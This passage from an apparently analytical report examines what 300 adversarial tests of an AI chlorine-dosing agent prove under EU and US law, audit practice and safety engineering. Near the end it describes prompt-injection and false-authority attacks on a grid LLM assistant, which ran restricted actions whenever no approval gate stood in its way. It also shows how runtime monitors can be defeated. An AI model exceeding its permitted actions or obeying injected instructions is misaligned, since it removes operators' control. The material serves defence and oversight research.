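The utility is largely free to design its own tests in the twin, because the Act does not apply to testing before launch unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. The results matter legally when the utility uses them to show that the finished system complies.

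### "Unauthorised third parties"

The general security duty in Article 15 requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it by exploiting its vulnerabilities. That covers an outsider with a stolen password. It probably also covers a former employee whose login still works, because the right to use the login ended with the job. It does not cover an operator on shift who lowers the chlorine target out of malice, since the operator is authorised, belongs to the utility and exploits no vulnerability. Courts have not yet interpreted the phrase because the duty does not apply yet.

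Other duties in the Act partly fill this gap. Providers have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An example would be an operator letting the agent handle alarms it was never meant to. Deliberate sabotage might count too, and after the convictions in Queensland, Kansas and Ohio, a provider could hardly call sabotage by staff unforeseeable. The rules on oversight and record-keeping apply whoever gives the command. The passage on manipulated training data isn't limited to a particular kind of attacker, so it may also cover an employee.

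Two other EU laws deal with staff more directly. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires many infrastructure operators to control access and manage the security risks of their personnel. The directive on critical entities requires the operators it covers to manage employee security and provides for background checks in some cases. Tests that imitated only outside attackers would give a utility little evidence that it meets these requirements.

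### Duties that begin at launch

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. For chlorine dosing, the safe state can't simply be "off", because the town would then receive undisinfected water. The deployer must give the job to people with enough training, authority and support. In the example plant's twin, a script stood in for the operator, so the tests are no evidence that the night shift could do any of this.

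The system must record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An insider who lowered the chlorine target a little each day would therefore leave a complete trail, as long as the log recorded setpoint changes and who made them.

The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, but within ten after a death and two after such a disruption. The reporting duty is narrower for providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws.

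### Conformity and presumption

Before launch, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure systems in Annex III, the provider does this without an outside body. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plan, then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The documentation must include test logs and dated, signed test reports, so the records of the 300 tests belong in it, and an authority can ask to see them.

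A provider has much less to prove if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one standard had appeared, on quality management. That standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so it cannot support a presumption that a particular controller resists attacks.

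According to DLA Piper, the law also presumes that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies the relevant conditions there. Passing a red-team exercise creates no such presumption, however many scenarios the exercise includes.

### What a regulatory sandbox adds

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system under an agreed plan. Each EU country must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. These sandboxes are legal schemes, unlike those in software testing, which are isolated computer environments. The utility does not take part in a regulatory sandbox by running tests on its own twin.

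At the end, the authority issues an exit report describing the activities, results and lessons learned. The company can use it as evidence in its conformity assessment. Other authorities must take it "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent. The exit report carries more weight than a private test report, but it is not a certificate, and the company still has to meet every requirement.

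Participants also remain liable for harm that their experiments cause to other people. However, if they keep to the plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator cannot fine them for breaching the AI Act. If the example utility tried its agent on real water in a sandbox and people fell ill, those people could still claim compensation.

### The rule for copies of the power grid

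Grid companies in North America face a more specific rule about copies. NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, regulates changes and security assessments in a standard called CIP-010. Version 4 is in force, and FERC (2025), the US federal energy regulator, lists it among the existing standards. FERC's order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved version 5, which will replace version 4 in 2028. *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) gives the date as 1 April, but counting 24 months from the order's effective date of 26 May 2026 seems to lead to 1 July. Companies may switch early on one of three dates, the first of which was in November 2026.

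For control systems with the highest impact on the grid, NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires an active vulnerability assessment "at least once every 36 calendar months". The company may assess the production system "in a manner that minimizes adverse effects" or use a test environment that "minimizes differences with the production environment". If it uses a test environment, it must document the remaining differences and the measures it took to account for them. Version 4 has the same interval and also requires a record of the differences.

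The company does not have to pass a test to comply. It can comply even if it finds 20 weaknesses, provided it records them and draws up a dated plan to deal with them. It must also list the differences between the copy and the real system, even if it finds no weaknesses. For the example plant, the list would include the scripted operator, the old decay rate and the missing supplier connection. Even where no law requires it, an honest list helps the board see which results to doubt.

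The rule is a modest security measure. If researchers published two flaws a year that each opened a new path into a plant, as assumed earlier, about six would appear between one assessment and the next. NERC also requires a paper or active assessment every 15 months, but a paper assessment may consist of reviewing documents. A vulnerability assessment is also usually narrower than an adversarial test, because assessors look for weaknesses without following an attack through to its physical effect.

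AI exposes another gap. Version 5 requires companies to test a change to a high-impact system before release if the change alters certain cybersecurity controls. A retrained model that set different voltages but kept the same logins and firewalls might not meet that condition.

The 36-month assessment also has an exception for equipment that cannot undergo it. Companies need approval for the equivalent exception today, but under version 5 they decide for themselves whether it applies and choose an alternative measure. FERC worried that regulators would be unable to see how companies used the exception, so it ordered NERC to write criteria and require reporting.

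None of this binds a water utility. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years, but it does not prescribe a test.

### Why banks test live systems and plants rarely can

Selected financial firms in the EU must undergo a much more realistic test. Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and must work on "live production systems". The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know about it. Afterwards the authority attests that the firm carried out the test as required, not that the firm is secure.

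A live test avoids many of the problems with twins and staging networks. The accounts have their real permissions, testers can find the forgotten modem, and the same people respond as would in a real attack.

Plants can rarely copy this because some of the harm could not be undone. A bank can cancel a false payment or restore a database, but a utility cannot undo the harm once people have drunk contaminated water. Industrial equipment is also more fragile, since unexpected network traffic alone can trigger a safety fault in a controller. Many plants also run around the clock, and a power station or chemical works might take days to restart after a shutdown, while a bank's website would recover in minutes.

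Utilities can still borrow parts of the method. Testers could attack the live office network and the remote-access system without warning the defenders, then stop at the boundary of the control system and continue on a copy of it. They could try the last steps of the attack on a treatment line that engineers have isolated for maintenance. The main weakness of such a split test is that it doesn't show whether an attacker could cross the real boundary.

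### Compensation under EU product law

Regulators can punish a utility before anyone is hurt, and victims can also sue after an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows people to claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People who fell ill from the example plant's water could claim against the controller's maker if a defect in the controller caused the illness. They could arguably also claim against the utility, because it produces the water.

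Three of the directive's rules matter for a system that has passed a security test:

- Courts consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when they decide whether a product is defective. A controller that works perfectly until somebody attacks it can therefore be defective.
- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from later updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. A pass on the day of sale does not settle this.
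- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If an attacker used a flaw in the controller to cut the dose, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, although it could try to recover money from the attacker.

The 300 tests give the manufacturer only limited protection from liability. In most cases it can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what the most advanced knowledge would have allowed people to find, not on what the company's own testers found, so it fails if a better team or a newer AI model could have found the flaw. If the manufacturer keeps updating the product, the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available throughout the period the product is under its control,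 so the defence gets harder as the tools improve.

The test report could even help the victims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses. If disclosed, the report on the example plant would show the alarms that failed to sound as well as the 300 passes.

### Negligence in the United States

Careful testing counts for more in US negligence cases, where victims usually have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The SANS survey suggests routine testing is still rare in industry, so a utility that ran 300 attack scenarios could argue it tested more than most.

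A company can do more than most of its industry and still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, decided in 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios and missed the weather warnings, but few tugs of the time carried radios for that purpose. The appeal court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts now treat following an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can reject that evidence.

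Breaking a safety law can amount to negligence in itself, but obeying it usually shows only that the defendant met a minimum. Ohio gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, but that defence applies to breaches of personal data and would not cover unsafe water. Many water utilities are public bodies, and immunity rules may protect them from some claims.

In a later case, Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care. A precaution is required if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

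B < P × L

Suppose a second, independent chlorine sensor would cost the example utility $20,000 a year, and an episode of unsafe water would cause $30 million of harm. The sensor is worth buying if it prevents more than one such episode every 1,500 years. The 300 clean tests show only that an attack's chance of success is below about 1%. Even with just one attack a year, that upper bound would have to be 15 times lower to show that the utility could do without the sensor. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but a lawyer for the victims could easily make the same point to a jury.

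The lawyer could also quote the joint guidance of December 2025. It is not law, but it recommends against letting AI control a plant without a human in the loop, as the example plant's agent does. If the testers had reported a weakness that the utility never repaired, their report would prove that the utility knew about it.

### The example plant's duties

The table lists the example utility's main duties if it is in the EU, its AI is high-risk, and it is both provider and deployer. The last row applies if the utility is in the United States instead.

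| Duty | What the 300 tests contribute |
|---|---|
| Test before launch against thresholds set in advance | Direct evidence, if the utility chose the thresholds first |
| Resist outside attackers | Evidence for the attacks and versions tested |
| Identify risks and judge whether the rest are acceptable | Some of the information, but not the judgment |
| Keep technical documentation | Signed reports and logs for the file |
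| State the system's tested performance and limits | Figures for the instructions |
| Organise quality management and sign the declaration of conformity | Nothing beyond the test records |
| Control staff access and manage insider risks | Nothing, unless the testers also played insiders |
| Assign trained people who can override the AI | Nothing, because the operator was a script |
| Inform workers before introducing the AI | Nothing |
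| Keep logs for at least six months | Nothing |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if necessary and report serious incidents | Nothing |
| Compensate people whom a defective product injures | No defence by themselves |
| Take reasonable care under US negligence law | Evidence of care, which a jury can find insufficient |

If the utility only deploys a vendor's system, most of the duties that the tests support belong to the vendor. The utility's own duties mainly concern oversight, logs, monitoring and its staff, and the tests do almost nothing to help meet them.

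## Does a pass show that safeguards work day after day?

Overseeing the controller, keeping logs and managing staff access are daily tasks that continue long after the testers have left. Financial auditors judge this kind of work too. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, its auditor has to find out whether two people actually signed throughout the year. Auditors call such a rule a control. The equivalent at the example plant is a safeguard, such as the interlock that cuts off the dosing pump when chlorine is too high.

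### Designed, installed and working

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2201*, which distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed in practice and the people who carry it out have that competence and authority. A rule can therefore be well designed but not operate effectively because nobody follows it.

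A control also has to exist. Assessors following NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The detailed procedures are in SP 800-53A. NIST announced the draft in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), warning that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for getting through inspections. NIST (2022) published the final version the following January.

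| Question | For the interlock | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design good? | Would cutting off the pump at this chlorine level keep the water safe? | Calculations, attacks in the twin |
| Is it in place? | Did the electricians connect it to the right sensor and set the right level? | Inspection of the plant |
| Has it operated effectively? | Did it stay on all year and act whenever it should have? | Logs, records of real shutdowns, regular trials on the equipment |

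A supplier's audit report may answer only some of these questions. The international standard ISAE 3402, reprinted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), defines two types of report on service providers. A Type 1 report covers whether the provider's controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a stated period, and it must describe the auditor's tests and the results. Under the PCAOB standard, a report without such tests does not provide evidence that the controls operated effectively. ISAE 3402 deals with controls that affect financial accounts, but American SOC 2 reports use the same two types for security.

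Even a good Type 2 report on the vendor of the example plant's agent could leave gaps. The vendor may exclude its own subcontractors from the audit. The report's conclusions may also depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The report offers no protection if the utility forgets to do so.

The 300 tests in the twin are good evidence about the safeguards' design. Under the PCAOB standard, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to assess design. The auditor follows one transaction from start to finish and questions the staff along the way, which is a much milder test than an attack. But the tests in the twin can't show whether the electricians connected the real interlock correctly, and they show the safeguards operating only in the twin, for a few weeks, with a script in place of the operators. The result is closest to a Type 1 report,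 except that a Type 1 report describes the real organisation.

A year of safe water would not show that the safeguards work either. The example plant's interlock could be disconnected all year without anyone noticing if the chlorine never rose high enough to trigger it. Similarly, auditors are not allowed to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, so they have to test the control itself.

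### What changes after the test

The sample audit report in the PCAOB standard warns that conditions may change and that "the degree of compliance with the policies or procedures may deteriorate". The table shows how this could happen at the example plant and which records would reveal it.

| Change | How a safeguard can stop working | Record from the live plant |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The running version behaves differently from the tested one | Version of the running model, next to the test results for that version |
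| Software patch | The installation resets a limit or reopens a connection | Comparison of all settings before and after the patch |
| Temporary exception | A contractor's remote access outlives the job | List of exceptions with end dates, next to the firewall's current rules |
| Staff turnover | New operators have never run the plant by hand, and former ones still have logins | Date of each operator's last drill; departure dates next to account closing dates |
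| Frequent false alarms | Operators acknowledge alarms without investigating | Time from each alarm to the first corrective action |
| Override | Technicians bypass the interlock and forget to restore it | Start and end time of every bypass |

Overrides can matter more than the device's reliability. Suppose technicians bypass the interlock for an hour every week while they clean its sensor, which is 52 hours a year, or 0.6% of the time. As calculated earlier, a protection system that fails once in 1,000 demands and has two demands a year has a 94% chance of working every time for 30 years. With the weekly bypass, the chance of failure on each demand rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and the chance of 30 years without a failure drops to 66%. This assumes demands arrive at random. An attacker who can see the bypass could wait for it, much as the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant benefited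 from a key switch in the wrong position.

Temporary exceptions build up over time. If the utility grants two a month and forgets to end one in ten, then two years after the test about five unnecessary ones will be open, none of which existed when the testers did their work.

Staff turnover affects manual control, which the plant needs as a fallback. If 15% of the operators leave each year, 39% of those who practised before launch will have gone after three years. The remaining operators may also become less skilled, since CISA and its partners warn that relying too much on AI can erode the skills needed to run equipment by hand. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. In the twin, the scripted operator stopped the pump two minutes after every alarm. If the plant's log shows that real operators acknowledge most alarms within two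 seconds and then do nothing, they are probably dismissing them without checking.

The utility doesn't have to retest everything constantly. Auditors may rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the company still has effective controls over program changes and access. They must eventually repeat the test. This approach suits the interlock, because it is simple and nobody should be altering it, but it doesn't suit the learned controller if the utility retrains it every month.

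The PCAOB standard adds that an automated control may depend on separate data, such as the table of rates behind an interest calculation. The chlorine level at which the interlock acts is such data. Somebody could change it without altering the program, so an auditor who checked only the program's version would miss the change.

### Written plans and actual practice

The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *A Performance Audit of Drinking Water Cybersecurity* (2026) combined a survey with technical checks. The auditors wrote to 507 contacts at community water systems, and about 117 answered. Less than a third of those had a plan for responding to a cyber event. A third of the plans had no procedures for manual operation, and about half of the respondents with a plan had not practised it or didn't know whether they had. So at most about one respondent in six could say they had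 practised a plan.

Manual operation can be necessary for weeks. In June 2023, an attack forced one Utah municipality to run its water system by hand for about three weeks. The water kept flowing, but recovery cost about $360,000.

Survey answers are weak evidence. The PCAOB standard ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again independently. Asking alone is never enough. The low response rate also weakens the evidence, because the systems that answered may differ from those that didn't. The Utah auditors therefore also had specialists check five systems, and the specialists found that at least three could improve basic protections such as network configuration, firewall settings and multifactor login. These checks are better evidence than the survey answers, but they covered very few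 systems.

CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched one critical infrastructure organisation's networks for intruders, at its invitation. They found none, but some of its safeguards were not fully in place. The organisation had designated several computers as guarded gateways to its control systems, but these lacked the secure settings and monitoring they needed. Ordinary office accounts could also reach the control network directly. Engineers who built a staging network from the organisation's plans might well have made the gateways the only way in, and testers would then have recorded a pass.

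The organisation's logs were also too limited for the investigators to search for every technique on their list, so their failure to find an intruder is weaker evidence that there wasn't one. One organisation can't show how common such problems are, although CISA notes that several findings match what Coast Guard teams have seen in similar work.

Larger audits have covered government office IT. GovTech Review's *IT security governance still lacking for many NSW agencies* (2025) describes an audit of 26 of the largest agencies in New South Wales, Australia, in which all five high-risk findings concerned ineffective IT controls. According to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*, four agencies gave people access without proper approval and five closed accounts late. IDM's *WA Local Governments Lag on Cyber, Audit Warns* reports that 60% of the weaknesses auditors identified at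 Western Australian local governments in 2025 had carried over from earlier years. These audits covered offices rather than plants, but the same kind of lapse shut down the Kansas water plant, where a former employee's login still worked.

### Audits of AI companies

Independent audits of AI developers face the same weakness. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. Under this rule, a pass at the example plant would expire if the engineers retrained the controller.

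Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any moment. They consider even rigorous tests of a model or system in isolation insufficient, because the risk also depends on the hardware and on how the company makes decisions.

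They also define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a utility that buys a model can't expect that much certainty about its developer.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may be hired before the standards they are supposed to apply are ready. Evidence about a whole period of operation will take months longer. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points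 out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House agreement does not specify who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer. But Brundage and colleagues share the concern and propose an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB.

### How many days to check

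Auditors rarely examine every day of a period. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, they do their fieldwork on a sample of days. The earlier formula for tests without a failure also works for days without a lapse. Let p be the share of days on which a safeguard lapses. If an auditor picks n days at random and finds no lapse, the 95% upper bound on p is

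p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 11% for 25 days and about 5% for 60 days. So a safeguard that was working on all 25 days checked could still have been out of action for about 40 days of the year. If the auditor finds one lapse among the 25 days, the bound rises to about 18%.

None of the example plant's 300 scenarios sampled a working day at the plant, so n is zero and the upper bound on p is 100%. Running another 3,000 scenarios of the same kind would not lower that bound.

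The choice of days matters as well as the number. Suppose somebody switched a safeguard off for May and June. An auditor who checks 25 days picked at random from the whole year has a 99% chance of including at least one day when it was off, but one who spends 25 consecutive days at the plant in January will miss the outage.

### Audits miss things too

Like adversarial tests, audits rely on samples and can miss problems. If a safeguard lapses on only two days a year, a random sample of 25 days has an 87% chance of missing both. Assessors who follow NIST procedures at the basic level of coverage look only at a representative sample. Audits under the PCAOB standard provide reasonable assurance, not certainty, and the standard acknowledges that collusion or improper interference by managers can defeat a control. Staff may also correct problems just before an announced audit.

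The auditor's sample comes from the plant's real working days, so a bigger sample gives a better answer. For anything the plant logs automatically, such as bypasses of the interlock, the utility can check all 365 days if the log is complete. Auditors can also make it harder for staff to prepare. Under the PCAOB standard, they should vary their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable. At the example plant, they could visit on a Sunday night.

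An audit can't replace the adversarial test, because a safeguard may operate exactly as designed every day and still fail to stop a particular attack. The utility needs both kinds of evidence, and it can combine them in a rough calculation. Suppose the twin is a perfect copy, and the 300 scenarios are a random sample of possible attacks, so that at most 1% of attacks succeed while the safeguards are on. Suppose also that an audit of 60 days found no lapse, so the safeguards are off on at most 5% of days, and that every attack succeeds on those days. The chance that an attack on a random day succeeds is then at most

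1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%

Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the combined figure holds with at least 90% confidence. Nearly all of the 6% comes from the days when the safeguards may be off. Ten times as many clean scenarios would lower the total only to about 5%. Checking all 365 days and finding no lapse would lower it to 1%.

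## What can cover the risks that testing leaves?

Even the last 1% applies only to the kinds of attack the testers sampled. To protect the town from everything else, the utility needs measures that work even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong.

### Physical limits

A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the spring that holds it shut. It contains no software, so it works the same way whether a saboteur, a tired operator or an AI agent caused the pressure.

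An interlock blocks or stops an action when some condition is not met. The simplest is a switch wired directly to a pump's power supply. A safety controller does the same job with a computer, so it can handle more complicated conditions. But the Saudi petrochemical attack showed that intruders can reach such computers too.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, shows how much a hardware interlock can matter. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. The older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its hardware interlocks protected patients, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer had left those interlocks out of the Therac-25.

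At the example plant, engineers can prevent an overdose by choosing a small dosing pump. At a normal flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, a pump that delivers at most 2.5 kilograms of chlorine an hour gives the earlier upper limit of 5 milligrams per litre. But the pump's size limits the chlorine per hour, so the concentration rises if the water slows down. At 40% of normal flow, the dose could reach 12.5 milligrams per litre and the water would take ten hours to reach the outlet. At the winter decay rate of 0.1 per hour, the outlet level would be

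12.5 × e^(−0.1 × 10) = 4.6

which is above the limit of 4. A pump that delivers at most 1.8 kilograms an hour would keep the outlet below 4 at any steady flow, even in water at 2 °C. The price is that the plant could no longer raise the outlet level to 3 milligrams in an emergency. The pump also needs a hard-wired switch that turns it off when the water stops, because otherwise chlorine would collect in one stretch of pipe.

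A small pump does not prevent chlorine from falling too low. For that, the plant needs both its mechanical minimum dose of 1 milligram per litre and a minimum flow. If the water pumps cannot run below 60% of normal, chlorine at the outlet stays above 0.2 milligrams per litre in water up to 22 °C, the top of the operating design domain. In a 30 °C heatwave, it could still fall to 0.12. The factory's summer closure cut demand to 44% of normal, which is below the minimum flow, so the plant would have to store or discharge about 78 cubic metres of surplus water an hour.

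Physical limits can fail without anyone noticing. A relief valve can corrode shut, or a technician can replace a broken dosing pump with a bigger one because the right size is out of stock. The utility therefore has to test the limits on the real equipment and treat a change of pump as a change to the safety design.

### A simple monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks a complicated learned controller and switches control to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, so they can use a learned controller that is too complicated to verify.

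The backup at the example plant could keep the water at normal flow and add 2.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre. With the decay rates used earlier, this leaves between 0.7 and 1.7 milligrams per litre at the outlet for any water temperature from 5 to 30 °C. An engineer can check this by hand. Running the backup all year would waste chlorine and electricity, so the utility still has a reason to use the learned controller.

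The monitor measures the dose, flow and temperature, and predicts how much chlorine will be left when the water reaches the outlet. It has to act before the prediction reaches 0.2, because the backup needs time to take effect. If limits in the pumps' own electronics prevent the predicted level from falling by more than 0.02 milligrams a minute, the monitor must take over at

0.2 + 0.02 × (response time in minutes)

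With a response time of ten minutes, the threshold is 0.4, well below the usual target of 1. If the response takes 45 minutes, perhaps because an operator has to confirm the takeover by phone, the threshold rises to 1.1. The monitor would then take over during ordinary operation, and staff would soon switch it off. If they lowered the threshold to prevent these takeovers, the backup would start too late. A slow stop path therefore makes the monitor ineffective even if its predictions are perfect.

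The monitor can also fail because it shares a sensor with the controller. In the earlier combination of a heatwave and slow flow, the real outlet level fell to 0.16. If both rely on a flow meter stuck at the normal flow, the monitor predicts 0.76 and does nothing. A second meter helps only when it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. If each meter is wrong 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. If a shared power supply also makes both wrong 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about 0.11%, or 11 times as much.

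The takeover signal needs its own wiring too. If it travels over the same network as the agent's commands, an attacker who controls that network can block it.

A related design has had some testing. Industrial networks rarely change, which gives intruders time to map them, so *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that keeps changing the network's addresses. Because these changes can delay commands and disturb the plant, a learned digital twin first predicts how each one will affect tank levels and acidity, and a shield rejects any change predicted to push them outside the safe range. On the SWaT water testbed, the system had no safety violations in 50 runs, compared with five for the most similar published system. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

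This is evidence that vetoing risky actions can work, but the shield supervises network changes rather than a learned dosing controller. It also relies on predictions from a learned model, which is harder to verify than the formula above. A separate check compares the water entering and leaving a tank, but it reads valve and pump states from the plant's network, where an attacker might falsify them. The researchers timed the full path from decision to enforcement only on a workstation.

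Even a well-built monitor protects only against what it measures. For example, it would miss the ammonia from the new factory, but a chlorine sensor halfway along the route would detect the drop in chlorine about two hours before the water reached the outlet.

### Starting from the loss

Engineers can decide which physical limits and monitors to build by starting from the few outcomes that would be intolerable. These are easier to list than the possible attacks, and protections designed around a list of attacks may not stop an attack that isn't on it.

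In Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven engineering, engineers assume that a determined attacker will get in. They choose the worst events an attacker could cause, map everything those events depend on, work out how an attacker would bring them about, and change the plant to make the events impossible or less harmful. At the example plant, they would start from the town drinking unsafe water and could choose the smaller dosing pump without learning which flaw would let an attacker in. The method is labour-intensive, so a utility can apply it to only a few events and still needs ordinary security against less severe harms.

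STPA-Sec is a hazard analysis with a similar starting point. Analysts list the losses to prevent, then the hazards (system states that could lead to those losses), and then the unsafe control actions that could create the hazards. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful in itself, badly timed, or wrong in duration. Analysts ask what could cause these actions only after listing them.

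| Unsafe control action | At the example plant | Constraint that holds whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Dosing stays off while water flows | A flow switch starts a backup dosing pump |
| Harmful when given | Maximum dose at very slow flow | The pump is too small to push the outlet above 4 milligrams |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The outlet valve opens before disinfection has finished | A timer relay holds the valve shut |
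| Stopped too soon or continued too long | An emergency increase runs all night | The increase ends after an hour unless an operator renews it |

The last column contains no attacks. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so fixing one flaw may prevent both.

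They tried the method in a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises with help from an AI agent. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version and did not have full knowledge of the system. Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. They also found mostly the same hazards, but the defenders missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

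The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 (52%), and 10 of the 21 (48%) at least partly succeeded. One successful attack exploited the drones' normal behaviour. The drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so a decoy can draw one away from the real threat, and the defenders had no protection against this. The teams could not settle the outcome of another attack without a practical test.

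Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but they had no comparison team working without it, so the exercise does not show how much it helps. The losses and hazards were much easier to agree on than the attacks. This supports building protections around the hazards, but the missed hazard shows that even the shorter list can have gaps. At the example plant, a team thinking only about the water could forget that a leak in the chlorine store would injure the staff.

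### An approval gate that the model cannot bypass

Physical limits cannot cover every decision. A grid operator's AI assistant, for instance, may start simulations or give advice that influences what people do. An approval gate in separate software can at least prevent such an assistant from acting alone.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested this design on a control-room assistant, using a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model can only propose an action. A separate layer checks that the action uses one of nine permitted tools and that its details are valid. For three of the tools, the layer then waits for the operator's approval. Each approval works once, only for that exact action, and expires after five minutes by default. The layer also inserts every number in the answer directly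 from the grid software, so the model cannot make one up.

The main test had 590 runs, of which 70 were adversarial. The attacks included hidden instructions in the data, corrupted measurements and false claims of authority. The layer contained all 70, meaning no unlisted tool ran and no restricted action ran without approval. The model proposed unlisted tools 15 times under attack, and the layer blocked them each time.

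Without the layer, the same model carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that required approval, and the grid software's results fully supported the numbers in only 39% of the model's answers. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the approval gate, all 45 actions again went ahead, which shows that the gate, rather than the model's own behaviour, had prevented them. The rules also held with three other language models.

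The assistant still gave some misleading answers. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs (3.5%), it chose the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records. One answer gave a forecast of electricity generation when the question was about demand. The number was genuine and correctly labelled, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error, but a hurried one might have acted on it.

The 70 clean runs, which are 14 tasks repeated five times each, support a much narrower claim than "the assistant is safe". If all 70 were independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4%. With 14 independent results it would be 19%, and even that assumes the tasks represent future attacks. The researchers warn that the bounds describe their fixed set of tasks, not live operation.

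The test also assumed that attackers could not tamper with the layer. The restricted actions were forecasts and a simulation of losing a power line, so the assistant never switched real equipment. A test program played the operator and approved the proposals. In three of the 60 ordinary approval runs, the assistant proposed an action on one power line when the request was for two, and the gate held the proposal for approval like any other. A gate can guarantee that somebody approved an action, but the action may still be wrong. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether human operators catch the assistant's mistakes.

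The example utility could put its agent behind such a gate without slowing it much, since the checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds. Most of the burden would fall on the operators, who may approve requests out of habit, as they may with two-person approval.

### Staged release and live monitoring

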